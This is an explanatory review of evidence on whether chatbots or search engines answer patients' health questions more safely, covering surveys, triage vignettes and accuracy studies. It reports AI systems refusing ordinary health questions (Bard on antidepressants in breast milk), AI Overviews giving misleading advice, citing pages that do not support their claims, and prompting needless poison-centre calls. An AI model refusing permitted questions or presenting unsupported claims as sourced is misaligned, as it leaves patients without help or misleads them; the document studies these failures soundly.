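# Can general-purpose chatbots answer patients' health questions more safely than search engines?

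## What is being compared, and what would count as safer

People use the internet to find out about symptoms, illnesses, tests and treatments, often before they speak to a doctor and sometimes instead of speaking to one. For most of the web's history they used a conventional search engine such as Google or Bing, which returns a ranked list of web pages for the reader to choose from. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have asked general-purpose chatbots the same questions. These chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, are designed for any subject and are not approved as medical devices. Each runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces an answer word by word.

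Whether switching from search engines to chatbots makes patients safer depends on how the same people would have fared with search. A chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous advice could still be safer if the web pages they would otherwise have read mislead them more often. Even a chatbot that scores very well on medical questions might not improve safety if people act on its answers no more sensibly than they act on web pages.

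### Who asks, and about what

More US adults still use search engines than chatbots for health information. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 68% had used a search engine for information or advice about their physical or mental health, 32% had used an AI tool or chatbot, and 80% had asked a health professional. Some of those who used a search engine probably read AI-written text too, because many search engines now show an AI summary (an answer written by a language model) above the results.

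Chatbot use has grown quickly. KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,002 Americans in February 2024 and reported that 95.6% used search engines for health questions and 32.6% used language models. (Their count of 642 language model users works out at 32.1%.) Their participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and tend to take up new technology sooner than the general public, so the similarity between this 2024 figure and KFF's 2026 figure is not good evidence that little has changed. Yun and Bickmore (2025) found 21.2% using chatbots and 98% using search in a Prolific sample of 297. When Mendel and colleagues followed up 281 people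 who used both tools, 62% said they went to a search engine first and 14% to a language model. They took much the same medical questions to each, and clearly preferred search only for administrative ones.

The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 why they use chatbots for health, and 34% said they ever do so for at least one of eight reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The most common reason was speed, cited by 28% of all adults. A quarter use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and a fifth to understand lab results. (An earlier Pew figure of 22%, which appears in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, is narrower because it covers only people who get health information from chatbots "at least sometimes".) The figure that matters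 most for safety is the 15% of adults who use a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF, with different wording, found 16%. If these people stay at home because of a wrong answer, no doctor has the chance to correct it.

The same respondents were warier of doctors using AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for things like diagnosis and treatment in their own care. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether such use would lead to better health (37%) or worse (36%).

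OpenAI's figures cover its own users worldwide. In January, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health care, with over 40 million people asking each day. In July, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million people a week, up from 230 million in January according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The count includes questions about everything from a puzzling lab result to a healthier daily routine, so it gives little indication of how many of those people were ill.

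In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort more than 500,000 de-identified health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. In about 40% of them, people wanted general information, though much of it concerned particular treatments and conditions. Nearly one in five conversations dealt with somebody's own symptoms, test results or illness, and in one in seven of those the patient was someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. Questions about symptoms rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are shut.

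### How each tool turns a question into something to read

Suppose, then, that a man of 58 notices a tightness across his chest at nine in the evening and picks up his phone.

If he opens a search engine, most of the work has already been done. Google describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links around the web and download the pages they find. Other software then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates and stores the results in an index, a very large database that leaves out some pages. The man is involved only in the last stage, when he types "chest tightness" and the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them.

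Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* explains how the search engine orders its results. The engine first estimates what the query means, partly with language models, so that a search for "change" can also find a page about how to "adjust" something. It then ranks pages by relevance, how well they work on a phone, and signs of quality such as links from other prominent websites, and also uses the searcher's location, search history and settings. The quality signals are indirect, because a link from a respected site suggests that a page is trustworthy but does not show that it applies to this man's chest symptoms. The engine considers his age, his medication and the fact that the tightness began on the stairs only if he thinks to type them.

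He gets a list of separate pages on heart attacks, acid reflux, panic attacks and strained muscles. Even if every page is sound, he still has to work out which one applies to him.

A chatbot does that combining for him. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which the model has to complete. Early in training, its predictions are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts a huge set of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the predictions are good. The model keeps no copies of the pages it was trained on. When the man asks about his chest, it uses its parameters to predict a likely next word (strictly a "token", which may be a whole word or a piece of one), then the word after that, until the answer is complete. Further training, some of it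 with doctors' feedback, makes the answers more like good replies to a patient.

At each point in a chatbot's answer, several words are usually plausible, and the choice among them is partly random, so the man and his neighbour might type the same question and get different advice. Testing each question only once therefore captures little of the range of answers a chatbot will give people.

Many chatbots can supplement the language model's parameters with retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to draw on. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also let US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so an answer about chest tightness could take account of a heart drug the man forgot to mention. In either case, the model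 still selects from the material and writes the summary.

The other big difference is that a chatbot can ask the user questions. A search engine returns pages for a single query, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, while a chat lets the user add details and make corrections over several turns. A good reply to the man's first message might ask whether the tightness spreads to his arm. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists asking for relevant context among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May 2026.

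A person who reads one fluent answer from a chatbot may never find out that the question is unsettled, which they could have learned from reading several web pages that disagree.

### Triage, and two ways of getting it wrong

The man first needs to decide what to do tonight, and a diagnosis can wait. Deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where, is called triage. The options include self-care at home, an appointment in the next few days, and the emergency department.

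A researcher could turn his evening into a vignette, a short written description of a patient used as a test case with an agreed correct answer. It might describe a man of 58 whose chest has felt tight for half an hour, starting while he climbed stairs, and whose left arm aches. Doctors would agree that he needs emergency care immediately. A second vignette might describe a woman of 24 who has had one sore spot on her chest since her first weights session, which hurts when she presses it, and no other symptoms. The agreed answer for her might be self-care, with advice on when to seek help.

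Telling the man to book an appointment this week would be under-triage, which means advice less urgent than the agreed level. Sending the woman to the emergency department would be over-triage. Under-triage is the more frightening mistake, but over-triage also does harm. It can lead to bills, needless tests and a bad night in a waiting room, and it makes other patients wait longer.

A single accuracy score can hide both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital trips. In a made-up group of 2,000 people with tight chests, 100 need emergency care. A tool that told everyone to stay at home would be right 95% of the time but miss every emergency. A tool that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies but cause 1,900 unnecessary trips. A useful test therefore reports two rates: how often a tool recommends emergency care when it is needed, and how often it avoids recommending it when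 it isn't. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, gave both in a briefing that Fierce Healthcare covered in July 2026. She said that on the company's evaluations, its latest GPT-5 models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed and avoided needless escalation 99% of the time. In the made-up group, rates of exactly 99% would mean one missed emergency and 19 unnecessary trips.

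That would be very good triage, but it would depend on what people typed, and the man might type only "tight chest" and leave out the stairs and the arm.

### Four meanings of "better"

Safety in the strict sense means less harm to patients. Harm is hard to count, so researchers often measure something earlier: whether the answer was accurate, whether the patient made a better decision after reading it, or whether the patient reached care in time. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

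Accuracy is the easiest measure to test because no patient has to take part. Researchers put the same question to both tools and compare the responses with an agreed answer. Suppose a man with chest tightness asks a chatbot, which calmly gives him a correct list of six possible causes, with heart attack fourth. His neighbour, who has the same symptoms, uses a search engine and finds a page that gets some of the physiology wrong but has a red box at the top telling anyone with chest tightness to call an ambulance. The chatbot's answer is more accurate, but if the man goes to bed and the neighbour calls an ambulance, the search led to the safer decision.

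The opposite can also happen. The neighbour might skim past the red box, settle on an accurate page about acid reflux because he had curry for dinner, and take an antacid. A chatbot that asked one question about his arm could have led him to a better decision, even with a less complete account of the possible causes.

A patient who makes a good decision still has to get care. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. These patients may get correct advice to see a doctor tomorrow and fully intend to follow it, but be unable to get an appointment or pay for one. It is unclear how much a tool can help with this. It might help by naming an open, affordable clinic, but a test that scored only the level of urgency would not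 measure that.

A tool that sent everyone with a tight chest to hospital could speed up care for heart attacks and still cause harm. A man having a heart attack would arrive sooner, but so would many people who only had a sore muscle. They would face a needless scare and a hospital bill, and they would lengthen the wait for the next person having a heart attack.

Counting harm requires finding out what happened to people afterwards and comparing them with similar people who used the other tool. Many wrong answers do no damage, because the symptom passes or somebody catches the mistake. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Serious harm is therefore likely to be rare per question, and a study would need a great many people to detect a difference between two tools. Even a large sample is not enough without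 data on outcomes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had half a million conversations but could see only the queries, and in records like those a chat that got someone to hospital in time can look much the same as one that kept someone at home too long.

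## What ordinary web search does for patients

Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 US adults to judge a medical case, search the internet about it and then judge it again. Searching made people slightly better at naming the illness but no better at deciding how urgently it needed care. They ran the survey in April 2019, before ChatGPT and AI search summaries, so the results provide a baseline for comparing chatbots with ordinary search.

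### Before and after twelve minutes of searching

Levine and Mehrotra wrote 48 vignettes, twelve for each of four levels of urgency: emergency care, a doctor the same day, a doctor within a week, and self-care. Each vignette was under 50 words and easy enough for a 12-year-old to read. Each participant read one random vignette and imagined it happening to a close family member. They chose a level of urgency, listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, and rated how anxious the problem would make them and how confident they were in their answers. Then they searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again. As a check on the agreed answers, 21 primary care doctors judged the same vignettes without the internet. They matched the agreed level of urgency 91.2% of the time and the agreed diagnosis 95.7% of the time.

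Before searching, 49.8% of participants had the right diagnosis among their three. Afterwards 54.0% did, a gain of 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.3). The gain was smallest for emergencies, at 3.1 points. Correct triage went from 74.5% to 74.1%, a change that chance could easily explain.

After searching, about 85% of people kept their first diagnosis and 87% kept their first triage decision, meaning their judgment about when to see a doctor. Among those who switched diagnosis, 478 went from wrong to right and 268 from right to wrong. Triage decisions got worse about as often as they improved, with 311 people correcting a mistake and 329 making a new one.

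Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people may search for support for what they already believe. The survey design may have strengthened this tendency, because participants had to commit to an answer before searching. Someone with real chest tightness might start searching with no firm view and be more easily swayed in either direction. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without searching, so part of the small gain in diagnostic accuracy could have come from thinking about the case for longer.

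The triage score is also more lenient than it looks. Doctors did not always agree on which cases were emergencies and which could wait a few hours, so the main analysis reduced the four levels to two by combining emergency with same-day care, and care within a week with self-care. A participant who read about a heart attack and decided to see a doctor within a day was therefore scored as correct. Before searching, participants got 87.0% of the emergencies right under this rule, though not all of them would necessarily have called an ambulance. The remaining 13% would have waited longer than a day or stayed at home. On the self-care cases, 69.3% were right, so about three people in ten would have sought a doctor that day unnecessarily.

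People could often tell that a case was serious without knowing what it was. They named the right diagnosis in only 40.4% of emergencies, compared with 67.4% of self-care cases, which is less often than their triage would suggest. This may be why better diagnosis did not bring better triage. A person who already thinks that crushing chest pain needs a hospital gets little immediate benefit from learning the name of the condition.

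Accuracy also differed considerably between some groups. After adjusting for income, education, health and other characteristics, Levine and Mehrotra found that Black respondents were 9.7 percentage points less likely than White respondents to triage correctly, and men were 4.5 points less likely than women. A tool that was only as accurate as the average searcher could still be a big help to people who are less accurate than that.

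### What people manage with no tool at all

Unaided judgement was less accurate on a stricter test. In March 2020, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, gave 45 vignettes to 91 US adults with no professional medical background and paid a bonus to those who did well. Participants had to choose one of three levels: emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. On average they got 60.9% right. This is compatible with the 74.5% in the 2019 survey, since choosing correctly among three levels is harder than choosing between two, and the vignettes were different.

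Schmieding and colleagues asked whether symptom checkers do better than the people who use them. A symptom checker is a purpose-built program that asks structured questions and returns possible causes and a level of urgency. An audit published in 2015 had already reported results for 15 of them on the same 45 cases.

| Agreed level of care | Correct triage, 91 laypeople | Correct triage, 15 symptom checkers |
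|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Non-emergency | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Self-care | 46.7% | 30.6% |
| All cases | 60.9% | 58.0% |

Laypeople and symptom checkers have similar overall scores but make different mistakes. Laypeople missed about one in three emergencies, and symptom checkers missed about one in five. The symptom checkers missed fewer partly because they recommended emergency care more readily. They recommended it in 24.7% of the cases that needed only self-care, compared with 4.1% for laypeople. One symptom checker, iTriage, recommended emergency care for every case it handled, and three others never suggested staying at home.

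A few symptom checkers were much better than the rest. The best, Harvard Medical School's Family Health Guide, got 80% of its cases right and scored higher than all 91 participants. It was no longer online by the time Schmieding and colleagues published their study.

Later evidence is similarly uneven. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. Half of the studies used real patients. The programs put the right diagnosis first in 19% to 37.9% of cases across studies, and average triage accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%. Results also varied widely for a single product. WebMD's symptom checker put the right diagnosis first 53% of the time on one set of general cases, but 3% of the time for emergency patients with hepatitis C. A chatbot that outscores "symptom checkers"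 may therefore have beaten quite good programs or ones less accurate than a patient's own guess, depending on which programs and cases the researchers chose.

### What can go wrong in a search

Many of the pages that web search returns do not answer the question, as Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found when they put 150 health questions to several search engines. Levine and Mehrotra's participants rated useful information as slightly difficult to find, even though they had more time than most people would spend searching.

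A wrong page can also rank highly, because ranking signals measure accuracy only indirectly, and a searcher who reads only the top two results will miss a correction further down. Some of the 268 people who dropped a correct diagnosis after searching may have read a wrong page that ranked highly, though others may just have had second thoughts.

The best-known worry about searching for symptoms is that it frightens people. In 2009 Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used search logs and a survey to study how people who start by searching for a common, usually harmless symptom go on to search for rare and serious diseases, an escalation they called "cyberchondria". In the standard example, many web pages about headaches mention brain tumours, although tumours cause very few headaches. None of the ranking signals that Google lists measures how likely a disease is, so a reader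 who treats the results as a rough guide to the odds will be badly frightened.

Levine and Mehrotra's results suggest that this does not happen to most people who search. Participants' average anxiety was 3.3 out of 5 both before and after the search, and their triage decisions for imaginary relatives did not become more urgent. Levine and Mehrotra also cite a trial by Martin and colleagues in an emergency department waiting room, where real patients who searched for their symptoms did not become more anxious.

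These results count fairly strongly against the idea that searching frightens the typical user. They are much weaker evidence about people with serious cyberchondria, because reading about a relative's invented symptoms for 12 minutes is not much like searching for one's own late at night, night after night. The average could also have stayed the same because some people became frightened while a similar number felt reassured.

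### When the first result is a model's answer

The search engine that those 5,000 people used has since changed. In May 2024 Google began showing AI summaries, called AI Overviews, to users in the United States, and later to users in other countries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries in March and April 2026, found a summary on 13.7% of all queries but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A person who types "why does my chest feel tight?" is therefore probably more likely to get a summary than one who types "chest tightness." The audit covered all subjects, so the rate for health queries may differ.

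In the same audit, the pages the summaries cited did not support 11.0% of the claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who clicks through to check it won't find support for it, and the ability to check sources is supposed to be search's advantage over a chatbot.

An AI summary in search results can have the weaknesses of both chatbots and search engines. It can hide disagreements between pages, as a chatbot's answer can, and it appears after a single query, usually without any question about the patient.

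In January 2026, the Guardian reported that health experts had found misleading or incorrect advice in AI Overviews for some medical searches. Some of the summaries covered normal ranges for liver blood tests. According to Gizmodo, these gave masses of numbers with little context and ignored the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Normal values can vary with these factors, so a person with liver disease could compare a result with the wrong range, decide that all was well and put off a follow-up appointment.

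Google disputed the findings, telling Search Engine Journal that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and were broadly accurate. It still removed the summaries for two of the liver searches, and when Gizmodo tried both, it got ordinary excerpts from web pages. Android Authority noted that the removal applied only to specific phrases the investigation had flagged, so a patient who worded the question differently might still have seen a summary.

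Google and the Guardian could both be right. Journalists looking for dangerous answers will find some even in a system that is accurate most of the time, and we can't tell from a set of bad examples or a general assurance how often patients encounter harmful errors. Google has growing reasons to correct mistakes, including legal ones. A German court has held it liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026).

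A larger check came in July 2026 from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. They analysed over 2,100 AI responses from AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search. They rated both an "unacceptable risk" for children, partly because of how they handled queries from a child in a mental health crisis. Google rejected this report too. The rating doesn't measure how often the health answers were wrong, because most of what the researchers looked at, such as homework and deepfakes, was unrelated to medicine.

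Evidence from French poison centres points to the opposite mistake from the one in the liver summaries, which is needless alarm. Google introduced AI Overviews in France on 23 July 2026. *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (Agence France-Presse, in Noovo Info, 2026) reports that calls in July and August rose by 22% at the Toulouse centre, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. By November the increase in Marseille had reached 140%. Many callers had trivial questions, such as whether they could eat a yoghurt one day past its date or a salad that had had a slug in it. Jérôme Langrand, director of the Paris centre, said that in at least half of calls people mentioned consulting Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologised for ringing about so little, but said that the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

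This is over-triage, and the burden falls mostly on other people. Katharina Von Fabeck, who directs the Marseille centre, said that it has a single telephone line, which intensive care doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. She described the danger of a delay as hypothetical. Staff are already under strain. Two doctors have given up their shifts in Paris, and the centres have asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year. A doctor who researches AI at Paris's public hospitals wrote to Google, Mistral and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to ask for better answers, but none had replied by late November.

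It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI Overviews. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and the callers' own accounts are even more so. But Google launched the feature across the country at once, so the launch alone doesn't explain why the increase was more than three times as large in Marseille as in Toulouse. Callers also named ChatGPT, which had been available in France for years. The figures come from the centres themselves, which are asking for money. Even so, a doubling of calls is a big effect, and Levine and Mehrotra saw nothing like it in 2019, when searching did not push people towards more urgent care. People reading a list of web pages have to decide for themselves whether to ring anyone, whereas a summary that ends with the poison centre's number, whatever the question, seems to advise them to call.

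Poison centres could notice the change because they log every call. Most health services don't record what their patients read beforehand. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when an AI answer harms someone, there is normally no record outside the company's platform, users have nowhere to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the harm. This helps explain why so much of the evidence about AI summaries comes from reporters and campaigning groups.

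People don't always read the summary at the top of a results page. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, watched 27 people search for health information in the summer and autumn of 2024 and asked them to think aloud. Their tasks included finding out whether the herb St John's wort works for depression and researching a health question of their own. Participants were wary of the AI Overviews and often skipped them for the ordinary results. The feature appeared while the research was under way, so habits could well be different now, and participants may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

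The date of a study therefore affects what "search" means in it. Levine and Mehrotra's participants searched without AI summaries. Mendel and colleagues carried out their survey in February 2024, three months before the summaries launched in the US, so the search habits they recorded mostly involved reading ordinary results. The people Wardle and colleagues observed had summaries on the screen. In any later trial that lets a comparison group search freely, some participants may read a model's answer before they read a web page. Unless the researchers hide the summaries or record when they appear, such a trial compares a chatbot with a mixture of web pages and AI text. It could find little difference even if chatbots were much better or much worse than the web pages of 2019.

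## Which gives the more accurate answer to the same question

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) compared search engines and language models on the same 150 questions. The search engines gave the right answer 50 to 70% of the time and the language models about 80%. The language models are probably more accurate, but by less than those figures suggest, because much of the gap comes from web pages that don't answer the question.

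### Turning a list of pages into a yes or a no

The questions came in three sets of 50 from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a research competition to build search systems that favour correct health pages over misleading ones. The 2020 set was about COVID-19, and the 2021 and 2022 sets covered other health topics. Every question has a yes-or-no answer based on medical consensus. The answer to "Does yoga help manage asthma?" is yes, and the answer to "Is starving a fever effective?" is no.

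The researchers put the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and to seven language models. The models included GPT-4 and the older model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, as well as MedLlama3, which had extra training on medical text. All seven are now well out of date.

A language model replies to the question directly, so its answer is easy to mark, but a search engine returns pages that somebody has to read first. *Search Engines, Large Language Models or Both?* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains how the team automated this reading. Software picked out the passage on each page that was most relevant to the question. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, then classified the passage as answering yes, answering no or giving no answer, with instructions to use only the passage.

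The researchers also simulated two kinds of searcher. A "lazy" user goes down the list of results and believes the first page that gives a yes or a no. A "diligent" user continues until three pages have given an answer, then accepts the majority answer.

Take the question "Will wearing an ankle brace help heal Achilles tendonitis?", to which the agreed answer is no. Suppose a search returned these made-up results:

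| Position | What the passage says | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists brace sizes and prices | No answer |
| 2 | A brace eases pain but does not heal the tendon | Correct |
| 3 | A brace speeds up healing | Incorrect |
| 4 | Explains where the Achilles tendon is | No answer |
| 5 | Exercise heals the tendon, and a brace does not | Correct |

The correct answer to the question is no. The lazy user stops at the second result, which gives that answer. The diligent user reads all five results, finds two noes and one yes, and also concludes that the answer is no. Although both users get the right answer, the search engine scores 40% because only two of its five results are correct. A language model that answered "No" to the same question would score 100%.

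On the real questions, the lazy user looked at between 1.4 and 2 results on average and the diligent user at between 4.3 and 5.5. The extra reading did not reduce wrong answers, and the lazy user did slightly better overall. Within the first 20 results, those further down were about as accurate as those at the top. This is mildly reassuring about people who only read the first page they find. Careful reading may still help, because the simulated diligent user only counts how many pages give each answer, while a careful person might also notice that a page recommending a brace belongs to a shop that sells them.

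### Pages that give no answer

The measured accuracy of search engines depends heavily on whether pages that give no answer count as failures. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that 60 to 70% of results were correct when those pages counted as failures, and 80 to 90% when they were left out. For example, if a hundred results include 60 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 pages that don't answer, accuracy is 60% with the 30 pages included and 86% (60 out of 70) without them.

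The lower figure is the share of all pages that give the right answer, while the higher one counts only pages that give an answer. The higher figure seems more relevant to safety, because a page with no answer wastes the reader's time but doesn't tell them anything false. However, someone who opens three such pages in a row may give up and guess.

On the higher figure, search looks about as accurate as the language models. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues reply that their simulated searchers skipped pages with no answer and still generally got fewer questions right than the models did. So the models probably do have a lead, but its size is hard to determine, partly because GPT-3 extracted the answers from the search results. Whenever it misread a correct page, the search engine was marked wrong, whereas a model's own yes or no left less room for that kind of mistake. The researchers acknowledge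 that the automatic extraction can make errors and planned to have people check it.

*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, published in September 2026, cites the headline figures of 80% for language models and 50 to 70% for search as evidence of a substantial advantage, but does not mention the pages with no answer.

Language models can also fail to answer, and counting all questions, including the unanswered ones, then puts them at a disadvantage. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine systems on factual questions in Chinese, using the lazy user to represent search. When they gave a definite answer, all nine had similar accuracy, from 73.2% to 78.9%. Qwen-Max, a language model from Alibaba, was the most accurate, but it gave a definite answer to only 42.7% of the questions. When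 the researchers counted the rest as errors, it came last, with 33.7%. The search engines scored between 61.6% and 71.8% on that measure, ahead of every language model.

A chatbot scores zero on the stricter measure whether it confidently recommends the wrong dose or says it isn't sure and suggests asking a pharmacist. These results therefore don't show that search is the safer tool.

### How much the wording matters

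Fernández-Pichel and colleagues asked the models each question in more than one way. In one version they gave the question with no context, which is roughly what a patient would type. In another they added an "expert" introduction that mentioned things like research from PubMed, a database of medical papers. These are the scores from the earlier version of the study on the 50 questions from 2022:

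| Model | Question with no context | With the expert introduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 88% |
| ChatGPT | 76% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 74% | 84% |
| text-davinci-003 | 76% | 72% |
| text-davinci-002 | 76% | 68% |
| FlanT5 | 56% | 74% |

Adding a few sentences to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but hardly any patient would think to add them. This gain is as large as many of the differences the study measured between search engines and models. The same sentences made two of the older models less accurate. Showing a model a few solved questions first could also help, and raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 76% to 88%, but patients don't do that either.

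Each set had only 50 questions, so ChatGPT's 14-point difference amounts to seven questions, and most of the differences between the leading models could be due to chance. The choice of questions affected scores at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-4 scored only 66% on the 2021 questions, even with the expert introduction, although its results look steady in the table.

A model may also have seen the answers before, since the TREC questions are public. To test for this, the researchers asked models to complete the explanatory text that accompanies each question, once without naming the source and once naming it. If naming the source brought the text closer to the original, the model had probably seen the original in training. GPT-4 showed signs of this for the 2020 and 2021 sets, but no model did for the 2022 set. Several models still did well on that set, so this is unlikely to explain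 most of the models' success, although the test can miss cases of memorization.

### Questions that defeat both tools

With no context, all of the models in the earlier version got the same 8% of the 2020 questions wrong, as well as the same 12% of the 2021 questions and 4% of the 2022 questions. The most common and most worrying reason was that the answer contradicted medical consensus. For example, when asked whether hydroxychloroquine can worsen COVID-19, ChatGPT said there was no evidence that it does.

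A search engine would not have served a patient much better on these questions. On average, 60% of the top ten search results were correct across all the 2022 questions, but 4% were correct on the questions that the models had failed. The figure fell from 53% to 6% for the COVID-19 set and from 50% to 23% for 2021. The two tools' worst failures largely overlap, perhaps because the models learned from much the same web pages that the search engines rank. Checking a chatbot's answer with a search may therefore work well for ordinary mistakes but badly for questions where the web itself is wrong.

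Other errors were less dangerous than the marking implies. When asked "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?", models replied that no one should swallow bleach. That was reasonable advice for a frightened person in 2020, but it was marked wrong because the agreed answer was yes, since bleach disinfects surfaces.

### What retrieval adds

A language model that draws on search results should be more accurate than a model or a search engine alone. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested this by giving five of the models passages from Google's top five results along with each question. They report that this improved the accuracy of smaller models by up to 30%. Text-davinci-002 had one of the largest gains, rising from 36% to over 70% on the 2021 questions. On some question sets, a weak model with a good passage matched GPT-4.

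Stronger models improved less when given a passage, and sometimes did worse. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse with a passage from Google than without one. When the researchers left out the expert introduction to the questions, only two comparisons were statistically significant. Five models, five passages and three sets of questions make 75 comparisons, so chance alone could easily produce two significant results. The researchers say they had too few questions and call the results inconclusive, which seems right.

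The models hardly ever failed when the researchers gave them three correct passages at once, but accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions. A model with retrieval can therefore repeat its search engine's mistakes, even on a question it would have answered correctly by itself.

It is less clear that commercial products use their sources in this way. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with marking criteria written by doctors for each question. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them, far more often than for everyday queries. The overviews cited fewer than half of the pages in the top five ordinary results. They leaned more towards commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less towards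 hospitals and government services. The cited pages scored slightly lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the overview statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages contained that advice. The estimated share of unsupported statements, 43.3%, is much higher than the 11% in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, though that audit used simpler queries and a different checker.

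Overviews whose sources supported them scored no better on the doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness than those whose sources did not, and overviews with no citations scored as well as those with several. Google's model may be answering mostly from its training and attaching links afterwards, or the cited pages may often lack what the doctors wanted. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not run the same model without retrieval. In either case, links under a health answer are weak evidence that the answer is right.

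The study graded only the overviews against the doctors' criteria. It assessed the ordinary results below them for credibility, using signs such as a named author and a date, so it cannot show whether the overviews are more accurate than those results.

### What the specialists were rating

Doctors and other experts have run smaller comparisons in their own fields. The chatbot did better in most of them, but they measured such different things that their results can't be combined into one conclusion about accuracy.

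*ChatGPT vs Google for Queries Related to Dementia and Other Cognitive Decline* (Hristidis, Ruggiano and colleagues, 2023) compared the two tools' answers to 60 queries in March 2023. Half the queries were factual and half were about finding or paying for care. Three experts rated whether the answers were up to date, relevant, objective and from a reliable source. ChatGPT's answers were more relevant. Google did better on dates and sources, since ChatGPT gave no sources. Google's text was also easier to read, at about the level of a 15-year-old, compared with an 18-year-old for ChatGPT's. Nobody rated whether the answers were medically correct, although the paper's conclusion credits ChatGPT with higher accuracy.

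In *Clinical Accuracy of Large Language Models and Google Search Responses* (Sezgin, Chekeni and colleagues, 2023), two physicians rated the accuracy of answers to 14 questions about postpartum depression in April 2023 by comparing them with answers from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. On a scale from 0 to 4, ChatGPT running GPT-4 averaged 3.93, Google's chatbot Bard 2.75 and Google search 2.39. The search score covers only what appeared on the first screen, because the physicians didn't open any links, though most people who use a search engine do.

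Bard's average also depends on whether refusals are counted. It refused to answer four of the questions, including whether antidepressants can pass into breast milk, and each refusal scored 0. On the ten questions it did answer, it averaged 3.85, almost the same as ChatGPT. An inaccurate answer scored 1, so Bard would have scored higher by answering the four questions inaccurately than by refusing.

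Both studies tested products that have since changed. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources, Bard has become Gemini, and the Google results page that the experts rated had no AI Overview.

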